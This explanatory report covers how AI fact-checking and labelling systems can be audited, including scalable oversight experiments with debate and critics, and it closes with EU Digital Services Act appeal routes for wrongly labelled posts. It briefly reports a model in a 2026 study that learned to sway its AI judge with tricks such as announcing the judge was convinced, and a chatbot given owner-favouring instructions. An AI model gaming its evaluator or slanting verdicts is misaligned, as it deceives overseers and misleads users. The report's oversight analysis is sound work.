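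To let an auditor check how posts are selected for review, a platform would have to keep a separate record of the posts its software sent to fact-checkers or AI note writers and those it held back. The auditor could then compare false posts with similar reach and see whether one party's were more likely to be sent for review.

An auditor would need a dated history of every change to the system's prompts, permitted sources and search rankings to catch instructions like the one about Musk and Trump. Companies can leave changes out of that history, so the auditor should also ask the public bot the same questions every day about the owner, the company and leading politicians. Three days of unusual answers on one subject would show up in the daily results even if the month's average accuracy hadn't changed.

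## Checking verdicts that the overseers cannot judge themselves

An audit that treats people's verdicts as correct becomes misleading once the system is more accurate than the people. Suppose a system judges 100 yes-or-no claims and gets 95 right. A human panel judges the same claims and gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 76 | 19 |
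| System wrong | 4 | 1 |

The panel and the system agree on 77 claims, of which both get 76 right and one wrong. An auditor who uses the panel as the reference standard will report that the system is 77 per cent accurate. On the 23 claims where they disagree, the system is right on 19 (83 per cent), so a platform that let the panel overrule the system would fix four mistakes and introduce 19.

A perfect system would score 80 per cent against this panel, and a system that reproduced all the panel's mistakes would score 100. Training the system to match the panel would therefore make it less accurate.

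An auditor who knows how accurate the panel is can correct the score. If *p* is the panel's accuracy, *s* the system's and *a* the share of claims on which they agree, then *a* = *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), which gives:

*s* = (*a* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

With *a* at 0.77 and *p* at 0.80, the formula gives the correct value of 0.95 for *s*. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *p*. An auditor who estimated the panel's accuracy at 78 per cent instead of 80 would calculate the system's accuracy as 98 per cent instead of 95.

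The formula also assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. Shared mistakes raise the system's score. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 claims the system and the panel both trust the same wrong news report, and that on the other 80 they perform as before. The system's true accuracy falls from 95 to 76 per cent, but its score, the share of claims on which the panel agrees with it, rises from 77 to about 82 per cent. An auditor who still believed the panel was 80 per cent accurate would get a corrected figure of 103 per cent, which is impossible, so the auditor could tell that something was wrong. With only ten shared mistakes, the auditor would get a plausible 99 per cent for a system that is right about 86 per cent of the time.

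People and systems that judge content often rely on the same sources. Newsrooms and readers both accepted an AI-made picture of the Lavra fire as genuine because it came from a church spokesperson. Grok refers to Community Notes when it checks posts (Michigan Public, 2025), so an audit that used published notes as its standard would partly compare Grok with its own source.

Researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge the work of a system that knows more or works faster than they do.

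### Splitting a verdict into steps

Someone who can't judge a whole verdict may still be able to judge parts of it. A reader in Sydney would struggle to judge whether Ukraine staged the attack on the Lavra. It is easier to judge separately whether the cathedral burned, what hit it, and whether the pictures of waiting photographers are genuine.

Each part has its own evidence. Ukraine's evidence for what hit the cathedral is the drone fragments and, according to the fact-checking project StopFake, eyewitnesses who confirmed a direct strike. Russia blames a Patriot missile and, according to the German broadcaster DW, called the accusation a "crude fake". A reader can't settle the dispute by comparing the two governments' statements, but someone who knows either weapon could probably tell whether a piece of engine came from a Geran-2 drone or a Patriot missile.

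*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out a strict version of this approach, in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of small checks. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. If that limit is 30 per cent, a false claim passes all four of four checks at most 0.8 per cent of the time. The limit has to hold regardless of the model's earlier answers, because those answers can influence what the person asks next.

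Independent checks are hard to get in fact-checking. Four checks that all lead back to one news report amount to one check. If a single rejected step is enough to reject a verdict, a checker who wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound steps will also reject about a third of sound four-step verdicts. Somebody must still weigh the parts after a verdict is split, and Snopes and PolitiFact weighed them differently when they judged the supposed congressional pay raise.

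### Non-experts with a model's help

To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need questions that the overseers can't answer but somebody else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and experts. The participants work with the model to get the best answers they can without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

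Bowman and colleagues' own trial used answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a roughly 5,000-word story that they could consult for five minutes. They could question a chatbot freely, and they knew it was unreliable. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

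The trial's results come from only four people per task. Five worked on each, but the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided (84 per cent on the exam questions, against 57 per cent for the others), which makes sense in a test of non-experts.

A version for fact-checking would have volunteers judge posts with a chatbot's help, without seeing professional fact-checkers' verdicts on the same posts. If the volunteers and the chatbot together matched those verdicts less often than the chatbot alone, the human check would be reducing accuracy. This tests the method only on claims that experts can settle, and it may work less well on others.

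### Two systems arguing before a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. Each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has help finding them. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

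A debate can also narrow a dispute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debaters who zoom in on a flaw in one piece of the opponent's argument until the question is simple enough for a person to judge directly. Suppose two systems disagree about the conclusion of an argument with 1,000 steps. If they can keep identifying which half contains the disputed step, they will reach it in about ten rounds, and the judge will have to assess only that step.

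The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges, who could not read the story, saw three rounds of argument. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

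| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, assigned either answer | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the AI judges' accuracy, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more. But with a single adviser, accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. This is worrying for chatbots, since a user who asks Grok about a post hears from only one adviser.

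Still, these judges lacked information more than ability, and the verified quotations gave them some of that information. The researchers also kept only questions that every earlier annotator with enough time had answered correctly. Fact-checkers rarely have one complete text that contains the answer, and the judges in the study could not choose "half true" as a verdict.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

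Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to fact-checking, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They selected 68 judges from 650 people. Half of the judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones.

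A judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side that was wrong about half the time. Afterwards the judge gave a final answer. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

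| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The difference between the two methods was large for judges with mainstream views but under five points for sceptical judges, which could easily be chance.

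In 140 sessions, a judge started with the right answer and heard from a lone adviser who argued for the wrong one. The judge ended up wrong in about half of these sessions, and in 60 per cent of those with mainstream judges. Mainstream judges may have been less used to hearing a well-sourced case against their views.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though not by enough. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancy. Some judges may not have meant their ratings as probabilities, which would make both scores look worse.

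How much debate helps depends on how often the lone adviser is wrong. Judges ended with the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it didn't, as calculated from Rahman and colleagues' session counts. If judges responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with that adviser than with a debate if it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. If it was right 95 per cent of the time, judges would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

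Debate is a poor way to replace the verdicts of a good system. If a judge who was right 70 per cent of the time overruled a system that was right 95 per cent of the time whenever they disagreed, the judge would be wrong in nearly nine of ten of those cases, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. But debate can still help an auditor, who is looking for the 5 per cent of verdicts that the system gets wrong. Those are the cases where a lone adviser does the most harm and an opposing debater helps most. When a judge disagrees with a verdict after a debate, the disagreement is a good reason to review the verdict but usually doesn't justify reversing it.

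AI judges did better than people, scoring 78.5 per cent, when the researchers gave them the beliefs and backgrounds of the human participants. Without those personas, GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-4o was judging arguments written by copies of itself, so it may have shared the mistakes in them.

### When the persuasive side is wrong

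The results of the 2026 experiments are more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but that is still close to a coin toss. A lone adviser did not improve accuracy.

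Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined judges' answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the claim after the debate did not improve accuracy.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5 per cent) than a wrong one (8.6 per cent). In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1 per cent) than a wrong one (27.8 per cent). A platform that checks its labels with several copies of one model may therefore get strong agreement on a wrong verdict.

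In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion by having 369 participants judge debates about detective stories, each with a known culprit. In some debates the researchers changed one side's rhetoric but not the evidence, sometimes for the side with the right suspect and sometimes for the side with the wrong one. Judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the extra rhetoric. Speaking order mattered even more, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

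The researchers had kept only rhetorical changes that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. The result doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, who made both debaters more persuasive, whereas Liu and colleagues helped one side at a time. In practice, a false claim may well have the better advocate. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the others. That doesn't prove that telling people to look at physical evidence would help, but panel designers could easily try it.

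A critic can help a judge only if it knows more than the judge does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems while another criticised the solutions. The criticism helped AI judges in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges did less checking when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, overseers can easily test whether it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims.

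In their experiments, one independent critique produced almost all the improvement, and further rounds added nothing. Extra rounds may matter more when developers train a model on the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent learned to sway its AI judge with tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced. With a critic and a further reply, a weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as a stronger judge with one fewer turn.

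Systems can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. Volunteers with little time might prefer a resolved disagreement to a debate. But two models that rely on the same wrong source could resolve their disagreement in favour of the error.

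### Checks that need no better-informed judge

Some tests can expose mistakes even when nobody on the panel knows the answer.

An auditor can have the system give dated verdicts on claims that events will soon settle, such as whether a bill has enough votes to pass, and score them afterwards. The evidence must be limited to what was available on the day of the verdict, for the same reasons that Obama's health-care promise is a hard case. Claims that resolve within weeks are also unrepresentative, so a good record on votes is little evidence that the system judges vaccine claims well.

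The auditor can test the system on items whose correct verdicts are already known. For example, someone who took a photograph knows where and when they took it, and can also make an AI-edited version. If the system labels none of 300 authentic photographs as false, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about 1 per cent. The auditor should run the tests on a private copy of the system so that no user sees the fakes.

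Overseers can test a system without knowing whether a claim is true by rewording the claim, or attributing it to the other party, and comparing the verdicts. When a system calls one version true and an equivalent version false, one verdict must be wrong. If 12 per cent of such pairs conflict, at least 6 per cent of all the verdicts are mistaken. Asking the same question twice can also reveal an error. It would have done so with the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, which Grok also placed at Mehrabad airport in Tehran, according to Euronews (2025). The method can't detect errors that a system makes consistently.

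If a system states its confidence in each verdict, an auditor can compare that confidence with how often the verdicts turn out right. About 90 per cent of the verdicts given at 90 per cent confidence should be right. The auditor needs some settled or planted claims to make this comparison. The check is worth doing because a platform could then use the stated confidence to send doubtful cases to people. Human confidence is also somewhat informative. In Carro and colleagues' data, accuracy after a debate was 61 per cent overall and 74 per cent among people who were at least 75 per cent confident.

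Finally, a checker can look up each cited source to see whether it exists, supports the verdict and is about the same thing as the claim. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT said that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, which it said the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024. A checker who had never seen Glasgow could look for that post and reject the evidence if they couldn't find it.

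The Lavra case shows how differently these tests behave on one incident.

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | Labels on accurate reports of the fire, which neither government disputed | The AI-made picture, whose origin is still unknown |
| Planted items | Loose image matching, if the test included several photographs of one building | A one-off fault that put a rating on the wrong posts |
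| Same post, different wording or account | Any harsher treatment of Ukrainian accounts | A mistake that affected every account alike |
| Confidence against outcomes | A pattern of labelling doubtful matches | A misplaced rating that the software treated as certain |
| Opening the cited source | Labels on authentic photographs, which were not among the three images AFP had examined | The label on the Kyiv Independent's post, whose picture was among them |

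Opening the source works best of the five checks in this case, and it takes the least effort. Anyone could have compared a labelled photograph with the three in AFP's article in about a minute, without knowing anything about Kyiv, drones or watermarks. None of the five shows whether the label on the Kyiv Independent's own post misled people, so an auditor would have to ask readers.

### "Truthful AI" and the risk of capture

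Somebody has to run such checks and decide what counts as failing them. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that society could hold AI systems to stricter standards of truthfulness than people. It proposes that they avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Under this standard, an evaluator doesn't need to prove that a system intended to deceive anyone, which would be difficult.

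They envisage institutions that test systems before release and others that judge their statements afterwards. The standard suits labels quite well, because a label is itself a statement. A "false" label on an authentic Lavra photograph would count as negligent, since checking the cited article would have exposed the error. Facebook's decision in February 2021 to treat the claim that COVID-19 was man-made as a settled falsehood is harder to judge, because an evaluator would have to ask how strong the evidence was at the time.

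Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture the institutions and turn a truthfulness standard into a tool of censorship and propaganda. A captured evaluator would be more dangerous than a captured newspaper, because every developer seeking its approval would have an incentive to make its system repeat the same falsehood. The capture would also be hard to detect from accuracy scores. If a government made an evaluator mark ten true but embarrassing claims as false in a test of 1,000, a system that labelled every claim correctly would score 99 per cent, while one that repeated the official line on those ten would score 100.

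Some tests don't depend on anyone's authority, such as checking a verdict against the article it cites or looking for verdicts that contradict each other. These tests are worth having even where good judges exist, because a government can appoint a panel of judges but can't easily change what a cited article contains or make two contradictory verdicts both right. Having several evaluators with different funders would also help, provided they publish the claims they tested as well as their scores.

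### An audit of a platform's "false" labels

An audit along these lines could examine one month of labels in one language. The sample might look like this:

| Items | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled posts, chosen at random | 600 | Precision |
| Unlabelled posts that the software nearly labelled | 600 | False posts missed near the threshold |
| Other unlabelled posts, sampled in proportion to views | 600 | False posts missed elsewhere |
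| Hidden test items | 200 | Accuracy of the system and of the panel |

Three people would judge every item, each spending up to half an hour on it. This would take at most 3,000 hours, or about 19 people working full time for a month, which a large platform can afford. If 90 per cent of the 600 labels were correct, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points.

As in an audit for political bias, the members of a politically balanced panel would judge each post independently, without seeing the label, the account's name or the number of views. They would record a verdict, which could be "unsettled", a confidence rating and the evidence they used. They would judge each picture separately, so a post about a real fire with a fake photograph would get two verdicts.

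The test items would include authentic photographs that resemble known fakes, AI-edited versions of the auditor's own pictures, and true and false claims from obscure public records. Panel members shouldn't know which items are tests. The auditor needs the panel's accuracy on these items to correct the system's score, but 200 items give only a rough estimate. If the panel gets 80 per cent of them right, its true accuracy could be from about 74 to 86 per cent. If the system and the panel agree 77 per cent of the time, the system's corrected accuracy could then be from 88 to 100 per cent. The auditor should publish that range instead of a single number.

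In a second round, the panel would review every case where it disagreed with the system. Members would now see the system's evidence and the strongest objection that a separate model could find. The two would be equal in length and shown in random order, and software would confirm that the quotations are real. The auditor would use the separate model only if it had spotted wrong verdicts among the test items more reliably than the panel. Members would open the cited sources and vote again without discussing the case. The auditor would count a label as wrong if a source or record shows that it is, and list it as disputed if only the votes go against it.

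The second round must also include some verdicts on which the panel and the system agree, because any mistakes they share will be among these. Suppose specialists trace 200 of these verdicts to a primary record or the first appearance of a picture. In the example at the start of this section, they should find about three errors if the panel's and the system's mistakes are unrelated. If both had trusted the same wrong report on a fifth of all claims, the specialists would find about 50.

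The published results should give counts as well as percentages, and report fact-checkers' original ratings, matched copies and AI-written notes separately. They should also include the dated verdicts from both rounds, the sources, how often panel members disagreed, the software version and the platform's reply. The auditor could describe a private person's post without identifying them. The auditor has to keep test items secret while they are in use, since a platform that recognised them could treat them specially, but can publish each set after retiring it. An independent auditor working under the Digital Services Act would need access to the unlabelled posts and the software's scores to do all this.

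A monthly sample would still be likely to miss an incident like the Lavra labels. If one in 1,000 of the month's labels came from such a fault, a random sample of 600 would have a 45 per cent chance of including even one. The audit therefore needs an alarm that goes off whenever the number of posts matched to a single fact-check jumps within a day. Someone should then compare 50 of those posts with the original article the same day. If one in 20 of the matches were wrong, this check would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

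## What a person can do about a wrong label

A person whose post is wrongly labeled usually has to ask for the label to be removed, because an audit can show how many labels are wrong but won't remove one from a particular post. Whom to ask depends on who made the mistake.

Suppose Marta, a shopkeeper in Vilnius, posts her own photograph of a flooded street on Instagram on 1 March. A fact-checker rates an AI-made picture of the same flood "Altered", and Meta's software wrongly matches Marta's photograph to it. Instagram labels her post, shows it to fewer people and records a strike against her account.

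### The notice

Because Instagram has reduced the post's reach, Marta should get a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) by the day the restriction begins. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, and her options for challenging it. It must also disclose any use of software to find the post or decide what to do with it.

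If the notice discloses that software matched Marta's photograph to another picture, she knows to dispute the match. With only the words "false information" to go on, she may waste her appeal proving that the flood happened, which nobody denied.

Notices are often vague, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation. Its complaint against Facebook says users often can't tell why the company suspended an account or decided that a post broke the rules, so they have little to argue against.

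### Asking the fact-checker

Instagram lets people request a review of a fact-check rating from inside the app. According to its instructions as of May 2024, a user can ask once and should do so within seven days. The user must explain why the rating is inaccurate and link to a source. Fact-checkers try to answer within three business days, but Meta automatically rejects any request still waiting after 14 days. If several organisations have rated the post, all must change their ratings before Meta lifts the restrictions.

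She also has to leave the post up. Deleting it makes a review impossible and doesn't remove the strike, as Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* warns.

It isn't clear who will read Marta's request. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024) states that Meta does not change ratings, but Instagram's instructions say that the fact-checker "or Meta" may review them. Perhaps fact-checkers handle disputed ratings and Meta handles disputed matches such as hers.

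People can also get a label removed by correcting their post. StopFake's *Policy for Corrections* (2024) accepts either a correction or convincing evidence that the fact-checkers were wrong, and says that people usually get in touch after making a correction. This works well for someone who shared a hoax by mistake. But Marta's caption is accurate, so changing it to remove the label would mean admitting to an error she didn't make.

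In November 2020 PolitiFact withdrew a "false" rating from a video by the American conservative commentator Candace Owens on the day it received an appeal on her behalf. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, quoted the correction and Owens's statement that she had "got lawyers involved". The correction doesn't show whether the lawyers made a difference.

The medical journal *BMJ* had less success when it objected to a "Missing Context" label on one of its articles. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that worked with Facebook, had applied the label and stood by it. The *BMJ* then wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and Lead Stories answered it. EFF, a digital rights group, criticises Facebook for outsourcing the conversation as well as the fact-checking. Facebook's rule was that such appeals "take place independently of Facebook".

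There is a good reason to bar Meta from overruling its fact-checkers, since it could use that power to protect advertisers or politicians. But the rule leaves the organisation that made a rating to judge complaints about it. An appeal to a different fact-checking organisation would give the poster a second opinion and still keep Meta out of the decision.

### How often fact-checkers correct themselves

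Correcting a rating that software copies matters more than correcting a newspaper article, because one revised rating can remove labels from thousands of posts.

*Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose code requires them to correct known mistakes openly. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 members published 490 corrections and 19 published none. The median member made fewer than one correction per 100 fact-checks.

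Most corrections were minor. In a random sample of 299, only 56 changed the verdict or the method behind it. If the sample is representative, the whole network made about 92 substantial corrections in 21 months, or roughly one and a half per member.

The number of corrections seems low, given that professionals who rate the same posts disagree about a third of the time. But much of that disagreement is between neighbouring ratings, and a fact-checker who chose "half true" over "mostly false" has nothing obvious to correct. The count also doesn't show whether an organisation is careful or just doesn't admit its mistakes, so one that keeps an honest public list of corrections will look worse than one that quietly edits its articles.

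About 26 per cent of the sampled corrections came at least seven days after publication. By then, matching software could have been copying the original verdict to other posts for a week, and some users would have missed Instagram's deadline for disputing it. More than a third of the corrections didn't explain what had caused the error.

Of the 62 members, 58 let readers request a correction, but only 44 told readers how to complain to the network if the fact-checker refused. The study covers corrections on the organisations' own websites, so it doesn't show how quickly they changed their ratings on Facebook and Instagram.

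### The platform's internal complaint

Under Article 20 of the DSA, a platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after telling the user about its decision. Marta therefore has until the beginning of September to complain, much longer than Instagram's seven days. If her complaint shows that the restriction was unjustified, Instagram must reverse it "without undue delay". Small companies are exempt unless they run one of the very large platforms.

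A platform may restrict a post automatically, but it may not decide a user's complaint about the restriction by automated means alone. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. The law doesn't require an employee to read every complaint in full. A language model could presumably draft the reply for a person to approve, but if that person approves hundreds of drafts an hour without looking at the posts, it is hard to call the decision supervised. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) argues that the reply must at least properly address the user's objections.

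If the fact-check form were Marta's only way to complain about the lost reach, Instagram's automatic rejection after 14 days would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Meta may offer people in the EU a separate form, or may have changed the procedure since May 2024.

Marta's complaint should be easy to decide, because Meta's own policy limits matching to identical or nearly identical content, and anyone can compare the two pictures. Her complaint would be harder to decide if the fact-checker had rated her photograph directly and got it wrong. Meta could reply that it followed its rule, which is to demote whatever a fact-checker rates Altered. Her complaint would then go back to the fact-checker who had already refused her.

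Meta writes the definitions of its ratings, so a reviewer could check whether a post rated Altered meets Meta's definition without inventing a new standard. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to enforce their restrictions diligently and with regard to freedom of expression. A platform that follows a plainly mistaken rating after receiving proof of the mistake does not appear to be acting diligently.

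### Which verdicts the law covers

The rights in Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply only when a platform restricts visibility, payments, access to the service, or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Ó Fathaigh (2025) discusses how the law can protect people against the removal of posts classed as disinformation. The law's protection is less clear for people whose posts stay up with a correction attached.

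Article 17 lists removal, disabled access and demotion as examples of restricted visibility, but not labels. Husovec thinks a label arguably falls outside the article unless the platform also restricts the post, for instance by blurring a picture. He also excludes plain labels and warnings from the decisions that users can challenge through internal complaints.

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out how platforms file their statements of reasons, lists "Labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction. This suggests that the Commission thinks a label can count as one, but Husovec found that only Facebook was reporting labels this way. A form can't extend the law, so a court would have to decide whether a label counts.

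Labels that leave a post's reach unchanged may be rarer than one would expect. Meta says it generally labels "Missing Context" posts without limiting their distribution. But it also says that it doesn't recommend posts with this rating, and that leaving rated posts out of its suggestions "significantly reduces the number of people who see" them. By that description, a "Missing Context" label does reduce a post's reach, and the poster has a fairly strong claim to a statement of reasons and an appeal.

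Demotion before a fact-check is another borderline case. Article 17 mentions demotion, but Husovec distinguishes restricting specific posts from changing how a feed ranks a whole category, with the latter requiring only a general explanation. Leerssen (2023) proposes defining demotion as an adjustment made after a post has been scored on expected engagement. Under that definition, Meta's practice of lowering a post because a model predicts it is false would count as demotion, and Meta should tell the poster.

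**A note written by users.** Suppose Marta posts the photograph on X and a Community Note wrongly calls it AI-made. Husovec argues, using Wikipedia as his example, that a community's decisions are unlikely to count as the platform's unless the platform instructed the community. X also seems to treat notes as separate from moderation. Verfassungsblog (2024) infers from the company's 2023 transparency report that X dealt with disinformation only through notes.

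The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker than it used to be. X uses a program to determine when a note has enough support, and X's AI now writes about half of the published notes. A lawyer could argue that a note is X's decision, at least when X's AI wrote it. Marta would still have to show that the note restricted her post. Her best argument might be lost income, since Article 17 covers restrictions on payments and Musk announced in 2023 that posts corrected by a note would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue. If she earns nothing from X, she probably has to persuade the raters before the note's status locks after two weeks.

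If the chatbot Grok tells someone that Marta's photograph is fake, her post keeps its reach, her account is unaffected and she loses no payments. None of the listed restrictions applies, so these articles give her no right to receive reasons, file a complaint or use a dispute settlement body, however many people see the reply.

Anyone can report illegal content under Article 16, so she could try reporting the reply if, for example, it defamed her. If the platform rejected her report, she could complain under Article 20. But most false verdicts aren't illegal. The procedure was also designed for content that users provide, and it is uncertain whether it applies to text generated by the platform's own chatbot.

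### Outside the platform

If Instagram rejects her complaint, Marta can go to the Oversight Board, a dispute settlement body or a court.

| Where she can go | Her deadline | Who decides | Does it bind Meta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check review | 7 days | The fact-checker, or Meta in some cases | Meta lifts the label if the rating changes |
| Internal complaint | At least 6 months | Meta, under staff supervision | It is Meta's own decision |
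| Oversight Board | 15 days after Meta's final decision | The Board, if it selects the case | Yes, for that post |
| Dispute settlement body | None in the DSA, but a body may set one | The certified body she chooses | No |
| Court | Set by national law | A judge | Yes |

The Oversight Board hears a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's broader recommendations. The Board was set up mainly to review whether Meta should have removed a post or left it up. Marta's post is still up and her complaint is about a label, so her case seems a poor fit. The Board could help people like her more by recommending a change to the matching rules than by ruling on one photograph.

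Article 21 lets Marta choose any certified dispute settlement body with the right expertise. She doesn't have to complain to Instagram first. The service must cost her little or nothing, and Meta has to pay the body's fees if she wins. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex.

An out-of-court dispute settlement body can't impose its decision on Meta. Husovec calls such rulings "systemically but not individually binding". In his view, a platform may reject a particular ruling, but one that routinely ignores them without good reason breaches its duty to engage in good faith. He acknowledges that other lawyers think good faith requires only taking part in the procedure, which would allow a platform to reject every ruling.

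The body also has to apply the platform's rules. So it could easily find that Instagram mismatched Marta's photograph, but it might hesitate to overrule a fact-checker's rating, for the same reasons Meta might.

It is unclear whether people outside the EU can use this route. Husovec notes that the law doesn't restrict it to EU residents, and thinks a Nigerian YouTuber with European viewers could use it. The EU's highest court may have to decide how strong the connection to the EU must be, though. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, serves people and organisations in the EU. That would exclude Nataliia Shknieieva in Sydney, whose Lavra post Meta had mislabelled.

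Marta can go to court at any stage. A judgement would bind Meta, but the DSA doesn't itself create a right to sue over a moderation decision, so she would need grounds under national law. Few people would pay a lawyer over one photograph, but it might be worthwhile for a newsroom that had lost its advertising income for three months. Tourkochoriti (2026) contrasts the DSA's system of users' rights with US law, under which the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* affects what legislators can require of platforms.

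### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*. The centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but not X.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, without reviewing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
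| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

The centre makes a default decision when a platform doesn't send the disputed content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. More than 5,000 people submitted eligible disputes about suspensions, but the centre could review the content in fewer than 150 of them. A default decision may give the user some satisfaction, but the centre makes it without judging whether the suspension was justified, and the platform can leave the account suspended.

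When the centre reviewed the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59 per cent of the time. Including defaults, users won 88 per cent of all decisions. Neither figure measures how often platforms are wrong. The 59 per cent figure depends partly on which cases the platforms chose to send, because a platform that mainly sent cases it expected to win would have a lower overturn rate than one that sent everything.

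The platforms did much better in the misinformation cases, where the centre upheld all 12 removals it reviewed. (The chart shows only one outcome for these cases, and it can't be that all were overturned, because the text gives 65 per cent, for restricted goods, as the highest overturn rate for removals.) With so few cases, the true overturn rate for similar disputes could still be as high as 22 per cent.

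Another 310 reviewed disputes came from people who wanted a platform to take down misinformation. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 96 of these, or 31 per cent, and upheld it in the rest. For hate speech that a platform had left up, it overturned 70 per cent of decisions. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules, and those rules allow a great deal of false content, so the low figure for misinformation doesn't mean that most of the reported posts were true.

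These results don't show how the centre would treat Marta. The 12 cases were removals, which Meta reserves for misinformation likely to contribute to serious harm, and in the other 310 somebody wanted stricter treatment. The centre began accepting disputes about lesser restrictions, such as warning screens and demotion, only in March 2026. A dispute about Marta's lost reach should qualify, but one about a label alone might not.

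Even if she won, the ruling would probably come too late to help the post, because decisions took 65 days on average and interest in the flood would have faded by then. A ruling could still help if the label had contributed to a 90-day penalty on her whole account, but about two-thirds of that penalty would already have passed. She would also have to fill in the form in one of seven languages, which don't include Lithuanian.

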